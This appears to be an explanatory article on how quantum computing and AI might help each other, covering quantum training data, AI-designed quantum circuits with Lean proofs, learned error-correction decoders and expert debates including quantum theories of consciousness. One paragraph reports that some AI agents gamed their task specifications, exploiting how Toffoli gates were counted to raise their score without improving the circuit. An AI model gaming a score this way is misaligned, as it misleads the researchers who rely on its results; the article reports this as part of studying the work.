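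A model trained on data from density functional theory also learns that method's errors. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg et al., 2026) gives the example of cytochrome P450, a family of enzymes that break down most human medicines. The reactive form of the enzyme has several states with nearly equal energies, and approximate classical methods give different orders for them. More data from the same methods wouldn't show which order is correct, so quantum data would be most valuable for molecules like this.

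The number of atoms in a simulation is a poor guide to how much a quantum computer contributed. IBM (2026) promotes a 12,635-atom simulation of the protein trypsin that it carried out with Cleveland Clinic and the Japanese institute RIKEN. Even with only one orbital per atom, and one qubit for each of the orbital's two spin directions, a direct simulation would need more than 25,000 qubits. No IBM processor has nearly that many, so classical computers must have handled most of the protein.

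### The route from materials to AI

AI developers would benefit from quantum data only after a long series of steps. If a model trained on quantum-computed energies identified a better insulator for transistors, chemists would have to make it and confirm that it is stable. Engineers would then have to fit it into a manufacturing process before any AI model could train faster. Chipmakers worked on hafnium-based insulators for about a decade before Intel put them into its processors in 2007.

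Batteries have taken a similar time. In 1980, John Goodenough's group identified the cathode material later used in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, which Sony began selling in 1991. Better batteries could help data centres cope with an unreliable power supply, but they would not make the chips faster.

Scientific models could benefit sooner, because they would train directly on the data. But getting better at predicting catalysts would not necessarily make a model better at writing code or proving theorems.

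Classical AI can improve AI much more directly than quantum computing can. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a matrix multiplication circuit, and that engineers had added the change to an upcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That saving is small, but Google obtained it on existing hardware. No published case shows a quantum computer reducing the training time of a frontier model.

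### Quantum programs with machine-checked proofs

AI is already helping quantum computing. A language model can quickly propose a quantum program, but if the program needs thousands of logical qubits, no existing quantum computer can run it and no classical computer can simulate it to test it. Shirobokov and colleagues at Google therefore required AI agents to prove that their programs work, using the proof checker Lean.

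For each task, a researcher writes a specification that defines the problem, the allowed error and the way to count costs. The agents fill in the program, its cost and the proofs. The proofs use quantum Hoare logic, a system for statements of the form "if the state meets condition A before the program runs, it will meet condition B afterwards". An agent starts from B and works backwards through the program, finding the weakest condition that must hold before each step. A separate verifier checks the proofs and confirms that the agents haven't changed the problem, for instance by weakening the theorem they had to prove.

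Several teams of Gemini 4 agents worked on each problem and shared verified programs and notes on failed approaches in a wiki. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), members of each team also met in a virtual conference every four hours. Once both the wiki and the conferences were in use, 61% of the improvement on the three scientific tasks came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki.

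For everything except search, the cost is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a routine for loading numbers into amplitudes | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
| Slowing of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule for one femtosecond | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
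| Energies of cytochrome P450's reactive form | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The largest improvement in the table, the 290-fold reduction for arcsine, is the least important for applications, because arcsine is a small part of a larger algorithm and improving it may barely change the total. The earlier design also dates from 2018. Most of the gain came before the agents used formal proofs. A classical computer can quickly simulate arcsine circuits built from a restricted set of gates, and by testing such circuits the agents reduced the resource requirement to 4.15 × 10⁵. Allowing other gates and proving the result in Lean reduced it by another 11%.

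The fusion task needed formal proof from the start. The task is to simulate a fast helium nucleus passing through hydrogen, with 216 fixed protons and 218 electrons. The number of steps depends on the strongest total interaction in any state the qubits can represent, including impossible states with many electrons crowded together. The agents' program uses a quantum Fourier transform to place the electrons on a grid of positions, where at most two electrons, with opposite spins, can occupy one point. It uses interference to keep the crowded states from raising the number of steps. This reduces the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, though each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates.

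The program also needs fewer qubits, 4,338 instead of 5,650. One run uses about 10¹¹ T gates, and the full calculation repeats it 500 times. At 10 microseconds per gate, the speed that Hoefler and colleagues assumed, one machine would take about 17 years, compared with about 150 years for the earlier design.

For cytochrome P450, the agents developed an earlier proposal by human researchers to combine two ways of encoding the terms in the molecule's Hamiltonian. The simulation has to select one of these many terms and look up the rotations that go with it. Numbering the terms in binary saves qubits, while giving each term its own qubit reduces the operations needed for the lookup. The agents found a combination that reduced the number of T gates and, Infobae reports, cut the number of logical qubits from 481 to 333.

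Shirobokov and colleagues also improved Grover's search for computers that can make many queries at once. Compared with earlier methods, their circuits reduce the number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57 when finding all the marked items, and up to 1.22 when finding just one. The number of rounds still grows with the square root of the number of candidates. If every quantum search became 2.57 times faster, Gundlach and colleagues' crossover size would fall from 10²⁶ candidates to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is still far too large to help with training.

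The agents did not replace the human researchers. Some agents found loopholes in the specifications, such as a way to exploit how Toffoli gates were counted to get a better score without improving the circuit. The researchers and agents had to revise the specifications to close these loopholes. A proof in Lean guarantees only that a program meets its specification, so someone still has to check that the specification describes the right problem.

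### Circuits designed by Claude

Anthropic had published similar work a month earlier, using tests instead of full proofs to check the circuits. In *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and Harvard gave Claude plain-language descriptions of eight circuits and a program to check and score its designs. The program multiplied the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates to get the score. According to Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026), the team chose circuits whose behaviour ordinary computers could test efficiently.

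Claude reduced both numbers on seven of the eight tasks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. The combined figure fell by a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry routine and by a factor of more than 9,100 for a decoder used in DQI. That decoder now needs 2,395 qubits instead of about 190,000.

The eighth task was a division step in the arithmetic a quantum computer would use to break elliptic-curve encryption. A quantum circuit can't simply erase its intermediate results, because that would disturb the superposition, so it has to run the calculation backwards. This normally requires keeping a record of every choice it made. In a 53-hour run with occasional human prompts, Claude found a way to work out each choice from the numbers still in memory, so the circuit didn't need the record. Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu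 cổng tính toán* adds that Claude's first rules worked for small numbers but failed at 256 bits, and that Lean checked only some key statements, not the whole circuit.

| Design for adding two points on an elliptic curve | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 × 10⁹ |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 × 10⁹ |

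Claude's circuit uses one-seventeenth as many gates as the smallest earlier design, but 12% more qubits. Schrottenloher's design does better on the experiment's score, the number of gates multiplied by the number of qubits. Claude's circuit is therefore useful mainly for a machine with too few qubits to run Schrottenloher's.

Claude's design for a second DQI decoder cuts the number of Toffoli gates by a factor of about 12, but it can occasionally fail. It sets aside only 19 spare qubits for temporary results, though the worst case would need 665. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* notes that about one typical input in 10,000 needs more than 19. Such a failure rate may be acceptable in an optimization algorithm that runs many times.

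Human researchers have made much larger savings over longer periods. The Vanguard USA cites estimates for simulating the iron-molybdenum cluster that fell by a factor of nearly 150,000, from about 50 trillion Toffoli gates in 2017 to about 340 million after eight years of work by many groups. The AI results are smaller for complete scientific simulations, but they came much faster, and other researchers are already using the same approach. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis via LLM-Driven Verifiable Quantum* (2026) applies it to factoring.

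AI can also improve circuits for existing quantum computers. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve produced circuits for molecular simulations on the Willow chip that had a tenth of the error of earlier designs.

### Learned decoders and automatic repairs

AI can also help with quantum error correction. Each round of checks gives a pattern of results, and a classical program called a decoder works out which errors probably caused it. Different errors can produce the same pattern, so the best guess depends on how the chip's noise behaves. Conventional decoders use a simplified description of the noise, but a neural network can learn its behaviour from examples, including effects that are hard to describe, such as neighbouring qubits disturbing each other.

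Google trained its AlphaQubit decoder first on simulated errors and then on measurements from the Sycamore processor, and published the results in *Nature* in 2024. AlphaQubit made about 30% fewer errors than correlated matching, a fast conventional decoder, and 6% fewer than a tensor-network decoder, which is very accurate but too slow for practical use. Cutting the error rate by 30% lets a computation run about 1.4 times as long with the same chance of failure. However, AlphaQubit was then too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip. Speed matters as much as accuracy in decoding, which is why Quantinuum's recent test on Helios used GPUs to decode during the computation.

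AlphaQubit's 2024 test used one stored logical qubit. Decoding is harder during a computation, because a gate between two logical qubits can spread errors from one to the other. *Neural Decoding of Logical Clifford Circuits with Transversal Gates* (2026) tests a neural decoder on sets of 64 such circuits, in which different proportions of the logical qubits interact. The researchers used two Claude models to help write the software, and another Claude model and GPT-6 Astra to review the work.

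AI can also help maintain quantum computers. QuEra, which builds them from neutral atoms, had Claude develop software to recover a laser system after a fault. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* reports that the software succeeded in 695 of 700 trials and never falsely reported a recovery. It took seconds, while a human expert needs several minutes (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*). Faster recovery makes a quantum computer available for more of the day but doesn't change what it can calculate.

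### Whether the two could reinforce each other

Quantinuum's *Teaching AI with Quantum Data* describes a "virtuous cycle" in which quantum computers produce data to train AI, which then designs better quantum circuits. Quantinuum sells quantum computers and would profit from such a cycle. AI can already design better quantum circuits, and it has also proved theorems about quantum algorithms, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. But the models that did this work did not need data from quantum computers.

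The new cytochrome P450 design can be used to estimate roughly how much data a quantum computer could supply. One energy estimate takes about 1.3 billion T gates, far more than the roughly one million operations that Shirobokov and colleagues expect early error-corrected machines to manage. A later machine with a gate time of 10 microseconds would take 3.6 hours per estimate. If every run succeeded, it could produce about 2,400 estimates a year, compared with about 1,400 using the earlier design. At 2,400 a year, it would take about 40,000 years to match the number of examples in Open Molecules 2025.

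A few thousand examples could still be valuable if they corrected mistakes that classical methods can't. Skala is some evidence that a limited set of accurate calculations can improve a faster method, but classical computers produced its training data. To show that quantum data add something, researchers would need to train one model on quantum-computed energies and another on the best classical ones, then compare both models' predictions with laboratory measurements. They would need to use molecules for which classical methods disagree, and current quantum computers are too small to compute accurate energies for most of those.

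Faster progress in AI wouldn't necessarily make quantum data more useful. AI can improve classical chemistry methods as well as quantum circuits, and fewer molecules will need a quantum computer if classical methods can handle more of them.

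## What experts argue about quantum computing and advanced AI

Researchers who accept the same theorems and hardware results still draw opposite conclusions about AI. They disagree mostly about what future algorithms and machines will do. A few make the separate claim that intelligence or consciousness itself depends on quantum processes.

### The case for quantum AI

Spiropulu and Neven (2026) predict in the *Daedalus* essay *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old, in the 2050s. They expect AI with access to a quantum computer to have abilities that AI on classical hardware cannot have. Both have a professional stake in the prediction. Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's Quantum AI lab, and Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at Caltech, co-founded a company that develops quantum networks.

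The broadest argument for using quantum computers in advanced AI is that every computer stores information in matter, so the laws of physics determine which operations it can perform, and the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set of operations that physics allows. A weak form of this argument is easy to accept. A data centre with a quantum computer attached can do everything it did before and also factor large numbers, and an AI system could send it suitable problems, much as current models call other software. But physics also determines how much time and energy each operation takes, so the wider range of operations is no reason to think that the quantum computer would do much of the AI's work.

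The essay's more specific claims combine established results with hopes about how useful they will be.

| Claim | Established | Still a hope |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI with a quantum computer can factor large numbers quickly | Shor's algorithm takes polynomial time | That no fast classical method exists |
| Quantum computers can supply better training data | They can simulate quantum motion efficiently | That the data improve predictions people need |
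| Quantum links can reduce communication between data centres | Exponential savings on some tasks | Savings in training large language models |
| Networks can train in far fewer steps | A fast algorithm for very wide networks, under strict conditions | Suitable data and a practical QRAM |
| Quantum AI will beat classical AI at chess or Go | Quadratic speedups for search | That these outweigh slower hardware |

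The essay's strongest argument is that quantum computers could generate training data for AI where some experiments are nearly impossible. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of measurements from fusion fuel shortly before ignition would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, because each experiment lasts a nanosecond or less. A quantum simulation could replace some of these measurements, but even the improved design from Google's agents would take about 17 years to run on one machine.

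Spiropulu and Neven also point out that entanglement can help separated players coordinate without sending messages, and they suggest uses in bridge, in trading on distant stock exchanges and in distributed neural networks. In a standard example, two players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. To win, they must give matching replies, unless both received a 1, in which case their replies must differ. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement and about 85% with it. The benefit matters only when the players have no time to exchange ordinary messages, which is rarely true of computers training a model together.

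Those computers exchange enormous amounts of data, and the essay proposes sending quantum states between them instead. Holevo's bound limits how much this could save, because a message of n qubits can't deliver a full list of changes to billions of parameters if n is much smaller than the number of bits in the list. The proven savings therefore apply when the receiver needs only a short answer that depends on a lot of data.

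Spiropulu and Neven compare how many steps ordinary and quantum training take. If a network has about as many weights as there are training examples, n, then t rounds of ordinary training take about tn² steps. A quantum algorithm that Neven co-developed would take about n steps to load the data and then t log n to train. For a trillion examples and ten rounds, that is 10¹³ times fewer steps, just enough to offset the 10¹³ slowdown. With more data, the quantum computer would be faster. But this assumes a QRAM that completes each lookup in about log n steps. If every lookup took n actions, as in an active QRAM, the saving would shrink to a factor of about 25 billion. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that how to build a suitable error-corrected QRAM is an open question.

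Spiropulu and Neven also acknowledge uncertainty about whether the theoretical advantages of quantum versions of standard machine learning methods matter in practice. "We don't know yet," they say. Like Kerenidis, they say researchers will have to find out by trial and error on larger quantum computers, so there is little support for a confident prediction.

### The comparison with early machine learning

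Haimeng Zhao, who co-developed quantum oracle sketching, compares quantum AI today with machine learning before deep learning. Zhao writes on Quantum Frontiers that researchers then relied on support vector machines and careful statistical analysis because they lacked the computing power to try large models. Faster hardware later made large-scale experiments possible and led to modern AI. Zhao expects large error-corrected quantum computers to allow the same kind of exploration. Spiropulu and Neven similarly write that the basic design of neural networks has changed little since the perceptron of 1957 and that most of the progress came from hardware and data.

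The comparison with neural networks shows that a method can look unimpressive for decades and then succeed, but not how often this happens, because it starts from a famous success and leaves out the methods that never worked at any size. Early neural networks also had practical uses while they were still small, such as reading handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s. Small quantum networks have mostly lost to simple classical models in fair tests. Neural networks also benefited from GPUs, and demand from video games funded much of their early development. Demand from chemistry and code-breaking might similarly fund quantum computers, but nobody knows whether machines built for those purposes would suit machine learning.

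Zhao's theorems are better established than the comparison, but they concern memory. Hagar, in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, calls the result a form of compression and the paper a promissory note for hardware that doesn't exist. Hagar also suggests that machine learning appeals to Google because it fits the company's main business. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* does list several researchers who work at Google, including Zhao and Neven, and two others with posts at the company Oratomic, which confirms a commercial interest. But Shor's algorithm was also written for a machine that didn't exist, and anyone can check a proof, whoever paid for it, so commercial interests are a better reason to doubt the forecasts than to doubt the theorems.

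### The sceptics and the best replies to them

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will not meaningfully affect deep learning in the next decade or two without a major breakthrough. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if, among other possibilities, GPUs stop improving in the 2030s while quantum computers continue to get faster and cheaper. For matrix multiplication at today's sizes, with an error of 1%, the slowdown relative to GPUs would have to fall from 10¹³ to 100. That would take about 37 years if quantum computers doubled their speed per dollar every year and GPUs did not improve. Clustering would need fewer than six doublings, but it would also require cheap QRAM.

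A better objection is that the calculation assumes today's algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues accept that working quantum computers could let researchers test new quantum algorithms quickly, and that their model leaves out methods without a known running time, such as quantum neural networks. AI has made the assumption less safe, because Claude has found a new quantum algorithm for lattice problems. But AI systems have also found faster classical algorithms, including the ones for k-SAT, so faster discovery could remove quantum speedups as well as create them.

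In Polytechnique Insights' *Quantum computing and AI* (2024), Filippo Vicentini, who works on both subjects at the École Polytechnique, traces the hopes for quantum AI to about 2018. Companies' machines then had only a few noisy qubits and could run only short circuits. Researchers hoped that quantum neural networks built from such circuits could represent complicated patterns with fewer resources than classical networks.

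Vicentini now thinks quantum computing won't advance AI, mainly because input and output will remain slow. Even on optimistic assumptions, a quantum computer of about 2029 would read and write data no faster than an ordinary computer from around 2000. Running it faster would cause more errors. Vicentini also objects that quantum computers need many repeated runs.

The point about repetition is weaker than the one about data, because some algorithms, such as Shor's, need only a few runs. Quantum oracle sketching avoids storing the data but still has to read it. Vicentini's estimate that full error correction was at least 15 years away also looks less certain after the recent results on Helios. Vicentini has petitioned the European Union to fund the use of machine learning in quantum science, and isn't hostile to the field.

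### Aaronson's criticism of commercial claims

In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* (December 2025), Aaronson divides quantum companies into two groups that hardly overlap. One is trying to solve the real technical problems, while the other has concentrated on selling shares with promises about optimization, machine learning and finance. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* (2025), Orzel explains why the idea of using quantum computers for AI is persuasive. People hear that quantum computers are extremely fast and that AI needs a great deal of computation, so combining the two seems logical.

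Aaronson's main example is IonQ, whose chief executive told the US Congress that quantum computers, unlike AI, don't "hallucinate" because they are deterministic. In AI, hallucination means stating something false as if it were true. Aaronson explains that Shor's algorithm reliably gives the right factors because it comes with a guarantee, which classical algorithms can have too. He knows of no quantum algorithm that would make a language model more truthful.

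Another example is a 2025 paper by the bank HSBC and IBM about predicting whether bond trades would go through. Data processed on IBM's quantum computer improved the models' scores by up to 34%. When the researchers simulated the same quantum processing without noise, the improvement disappeared. Aaronson concludes that the gain was an accident of the methods the researchers compared and had nothing to do with quantum speedup. He thinks researchers should first demonstrate a quantum advantage on any problem, even a useless one, and only then look for a practical benefit.

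That rule may be too strict, since deep learning became useful before anyone could explain why it worked. But the HSBC result is open to doubt even without that rule, because if the improvement comes from noise, a classical computer may be able to get the same improvement by adding random noise to the data.

The two groups of companies also overlap more than Aaronson suggests. He praises IBM's hardware, but IBM also co-wrote the HSBC paper. He gives Quantinuum even higher praise, but it published *Quantum Computers Will Make AI Better*, an article that describes the company as "maniacally focused" on rebuilding language processing for quantum computers. A company can build excellent machines and still exaggerate what they will do for AI, so each claim needs its own evidence.

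The strongest reply to Aaronson's scepticism is that unknown algorithms may exist. Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy algorithms with some quantum advantage and expect many more. Aaronson agrees that major speedups may remain undiscovered, but thinks researchers may already have found the main ones. The main known applications have changed little in 25 years. Aaronson reports that he has no quantum investments but sometimes accepts fees to advise people about quantum startups.

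### What dates experts give

Most of the dates experts give are for hardware, and they refer to different milestones. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2025 that practical quantum computing was plausibly twenty years away. Aaronson notes that shares in several quantum companies then fell by 40% or more. In November 2025 Aaronson called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected machine would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election, even if only to factor 15.

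Craig Gidney, who wrote several of the estimates for factoring, made a more precise forecast in a comment on Aaronson's post. Gidney gave a probability of over 90% that by 2030 at least one group would reach an error rate of one in a trillion for Clifford gates on logical qubits. Two-qubit operations on Helios had about one error in 14,000, so the rate would have to fall by a factor of about 70 million.

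Only two of the forecasts are directly about AI. Spiropulu and Neven expect the two technologies to merge by the 2050s. Gundlach and colleagues found that quantum computers don't beat GPUs at matrix multiplication until after 2050 in nearly all the scenarios they tested. Both can be right, because an AI system could use a quantum computer for chemistry while GPUs still did its matrix multiplication. None of these dates comes from a survey of experts. Aaronson says that if AI matches people in most fields within a decade, all the other timelines will become unreliable.

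### Whether a mind needs quantum processes

Spiropulu and Neven also argue that classical physics leaves no room for free will, because everything in it follows from what came before. They say adding randomness doesn't help, because a random outcome isn't a choice either. They rely on a proposal by Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, that a moment of experience occurs whenever a quantum system enters a superposition, and that choice becomes possible at that moment. If so, they say, only quantum AI could expand human consciousness.

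The proposal's argument about free will has a gap because it uses the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome of a superposition happens in its own branch of reality. In that interpretation, the overall quantum state is as predictable as classical physics, so the same objection applies to both.

The proposal does suggest experiments. The most ambitious would link a person's brain to a quantum computer to see whether the person's experience changes. A simpler one compares isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas, in fruit flies and brain tissue. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, but their nuclei differ in mass and often in spin, a quantum property. The essay mentions unpublished data in which some isotopes were stronger anaesthetics than others. If the finding is confirmed, spin may affect anaesthesia, but that alone would not show that superpositions create experience.

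The best-known theory of this kind comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) traces it to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that these statements are true, and that human understanding therefore can't be a computation. The usual reply is that mathematicians would first have to know that the rules are consistent, and they can be wrong about that.

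Penrose and Hameroff placed the missing ingredient in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. In their theory, a superposition in the microtubules grows until it collapses by itself, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. Neven and colleagues instead propose that a moment of consciousness occurs when a superposition forms.

Even if Penrose is right that mathematicians can do something non-computable, his argument doesn't support quantum AI. A classical computer can simulate any quantum computer if it has enough time, so a quantum computer can't do anything non-computable either. Penrose's theory also needs a new physical law for wave function collapse, and no quantum algorithm uses one.

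In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a superposition could survive in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would therefore have about a million ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. Any particle that bounces off one of these ions in effect records which side the ion is on, and this destroys the superposition. The process is called decoherence. One collision is enough, because the colliding particle's wavelength is about 0.03 nanometres, far shorter than the distance between the ion's two positions.

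Tegmark found that superpositions in neurons and microtubules survive for 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the relevant brain processes take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. Even the longest-lived superposition lasts only one ten-billionth as long as the fastest of these processes.

Hameroff and others replied that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in their theory. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski's criticism contains a mistake about temperature. The theory originally needed superpositions that lasted 25 milliseconds and involved about 20 billion tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules. According to Ma and Wang, a 2014 version needs them to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds but to involve about 10¹⁵ tubulins, because a shorter-lived superposition has to involve more mass.

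Experiments on microtubules outside the body have reported quantum effects that last about 10⁻⁸ seconds, a tenth of the time the newer version of the theory needs. During these effects, energy moves about 6.6 nanometres, roughly the size of one tubulin. Rats are also harder to anaesthetize after taking a drug that stabilizes microtubules, which is evidence that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but ordinary chemistry could explain that too.

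*The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same title, defends a theory in which thoughts influence the brain through effects that decoherence doesn't destroy. It states that quantum computers use different effects. Even if this theory were correct, a quantum computer would not obviously bring AI closer to having a mind.

These theories are mainly about experience. Ma and Wang distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning, speech and action. If quantum processes are necessary only for phenomenal consciousness, a classical AI could match any human ability without feeling anything.

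The claim that human-level ability needs quantum processes is easier to test, and the results of 2026 count heavily against it. Penrose argued that computers lack mathematical understanding. AI systems on classical chips have since proved the Unique Games Conjecture and found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. Specialists had worked on both problems for decades without solving them, so the models could not have copied the answers from human writing. A defender of Penrose can say that the models don't understand their proofs, but that objection is about understanding rather than ability. Human abilities also show little sign of quantum computation, because people are very bad at factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, the tasks on which quantum computers have their largest known speedups.
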